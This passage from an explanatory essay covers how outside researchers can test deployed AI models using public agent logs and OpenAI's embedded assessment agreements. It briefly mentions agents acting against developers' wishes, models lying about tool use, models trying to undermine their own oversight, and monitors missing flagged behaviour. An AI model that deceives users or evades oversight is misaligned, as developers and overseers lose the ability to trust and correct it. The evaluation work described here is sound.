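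Testers also have to be careful about what they filter out. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examines 100,000 WildChat conversations but excludes immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. These exclusions suit a study of everyday failures, but a forecast based on the same selection would miss many of the situations in which models produce forbidden content.

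Another weakness of public data, which private traffic need not share, is that any developer can train on it. Zhao and colleagues themselves used WildChat to train a version of Meta's Llama 2. Outsiders often can't find out whether the model they are testing was trained on these conversations.

### Public records of agents at work

Since 2026, outsiders have had much better material for testing coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and made the logs public. The sessions contain 2 million tool calls, and more than 6,600 sessions include the agent's reasoning. About 69% of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code.

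These developers are early adopters, and the collection may miss sessions that they abandoned. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the true average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had ended in failure without being recorded.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers exported to public code repositories, and examines where agents acted against the developers' wishes. Outsiders can therefore study failures in real agent work without a company's permission.

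The largest collection comes from *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026). GitHub, a site for hosting code, runs agents for its users, and anyone can see the logs on public repositories. Richards and colleagues gathered 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, from May 2025 to September 2026 without asking developers to opt in. The logs contain the prompts, the agent's reasoning and every tool call with its result.

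An outsider could use these logs to attempt a deployment simulation for agents. AgentLogs provides the original trajectories and 28 million tool calls that a tool simulator could use, and much of the code should still be available in the repositories' public histories.

Outsiders could also check the forecast. About 17% of the sessions (roughly 111,000) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 26% (roughly 165,000) used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A researcher could have the newer model redo a sample of the older model's tasks, use the results to forecast its failure rates, and compare the forecast with the failure rates in its own sessions. Anyone could then recompute both the forecast and the outcome, which isn't possible with OpenAI's study.

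The results would apply mainly to one product, because GitHub's Copilot agent handled nearly all the sessions. The logs often lack context such as a project's instruction file, and a quarter of the sessions don't record which model was used. Public repositories also contain few of the customer records and internal systems that make an agent's mistakes serious.

Records of private work are still not public. Richards and colleagues mention a Microsoft study of 13.5 million coding conversations that published only aggregate results, and a smaller collection, TraceLab, whose researchers removed the prompts and the agents' output.

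### Asking developers to check a public set

Sheahan and Carroll want companies to check public collections of conversations against private traffic, as OpenAI did with WildChat. The company keeps its users' conversations private and publishes only how far the public and private rates differ in each category.

Outsiders could use these differences to correct their own forecasts. Suppose a model lies about tools 20 times per 100,000 turns on the public set and 50 times in live use, which is 2.5 times as often. If its successor lies 12 times on the public set, outsiders would forecast 30 times in live use. The factor may change as users and models change, so the company would have to remeasure it regularly. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's figure of 50, unless someone independent could examine the traffic and the graders.

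### Working inside the company

Some outside evaluators already see more than the public does. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. Users' conversations aren't on the list that ITPro quotes.

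None of the four tasks, as OpenAI describes them, is to measure ChatGPT's failure rates again:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models try to undermine their own oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months on this and will also examine OpenAI's internal use of its models.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to OpenAI's description, which thezvi quotes.
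- **Transluce** will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's work comes closest to testing on real use. Apollo has access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. It would also need a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how often the monitors miss something.

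Critics say the agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

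Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that was due to begin in early December. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. If those transcripts include replays of production conversations, Transluce could check whether OpenAI's graders judged them correctly. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

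Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. The two organisations also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information about how test results influence decisions to release a model.
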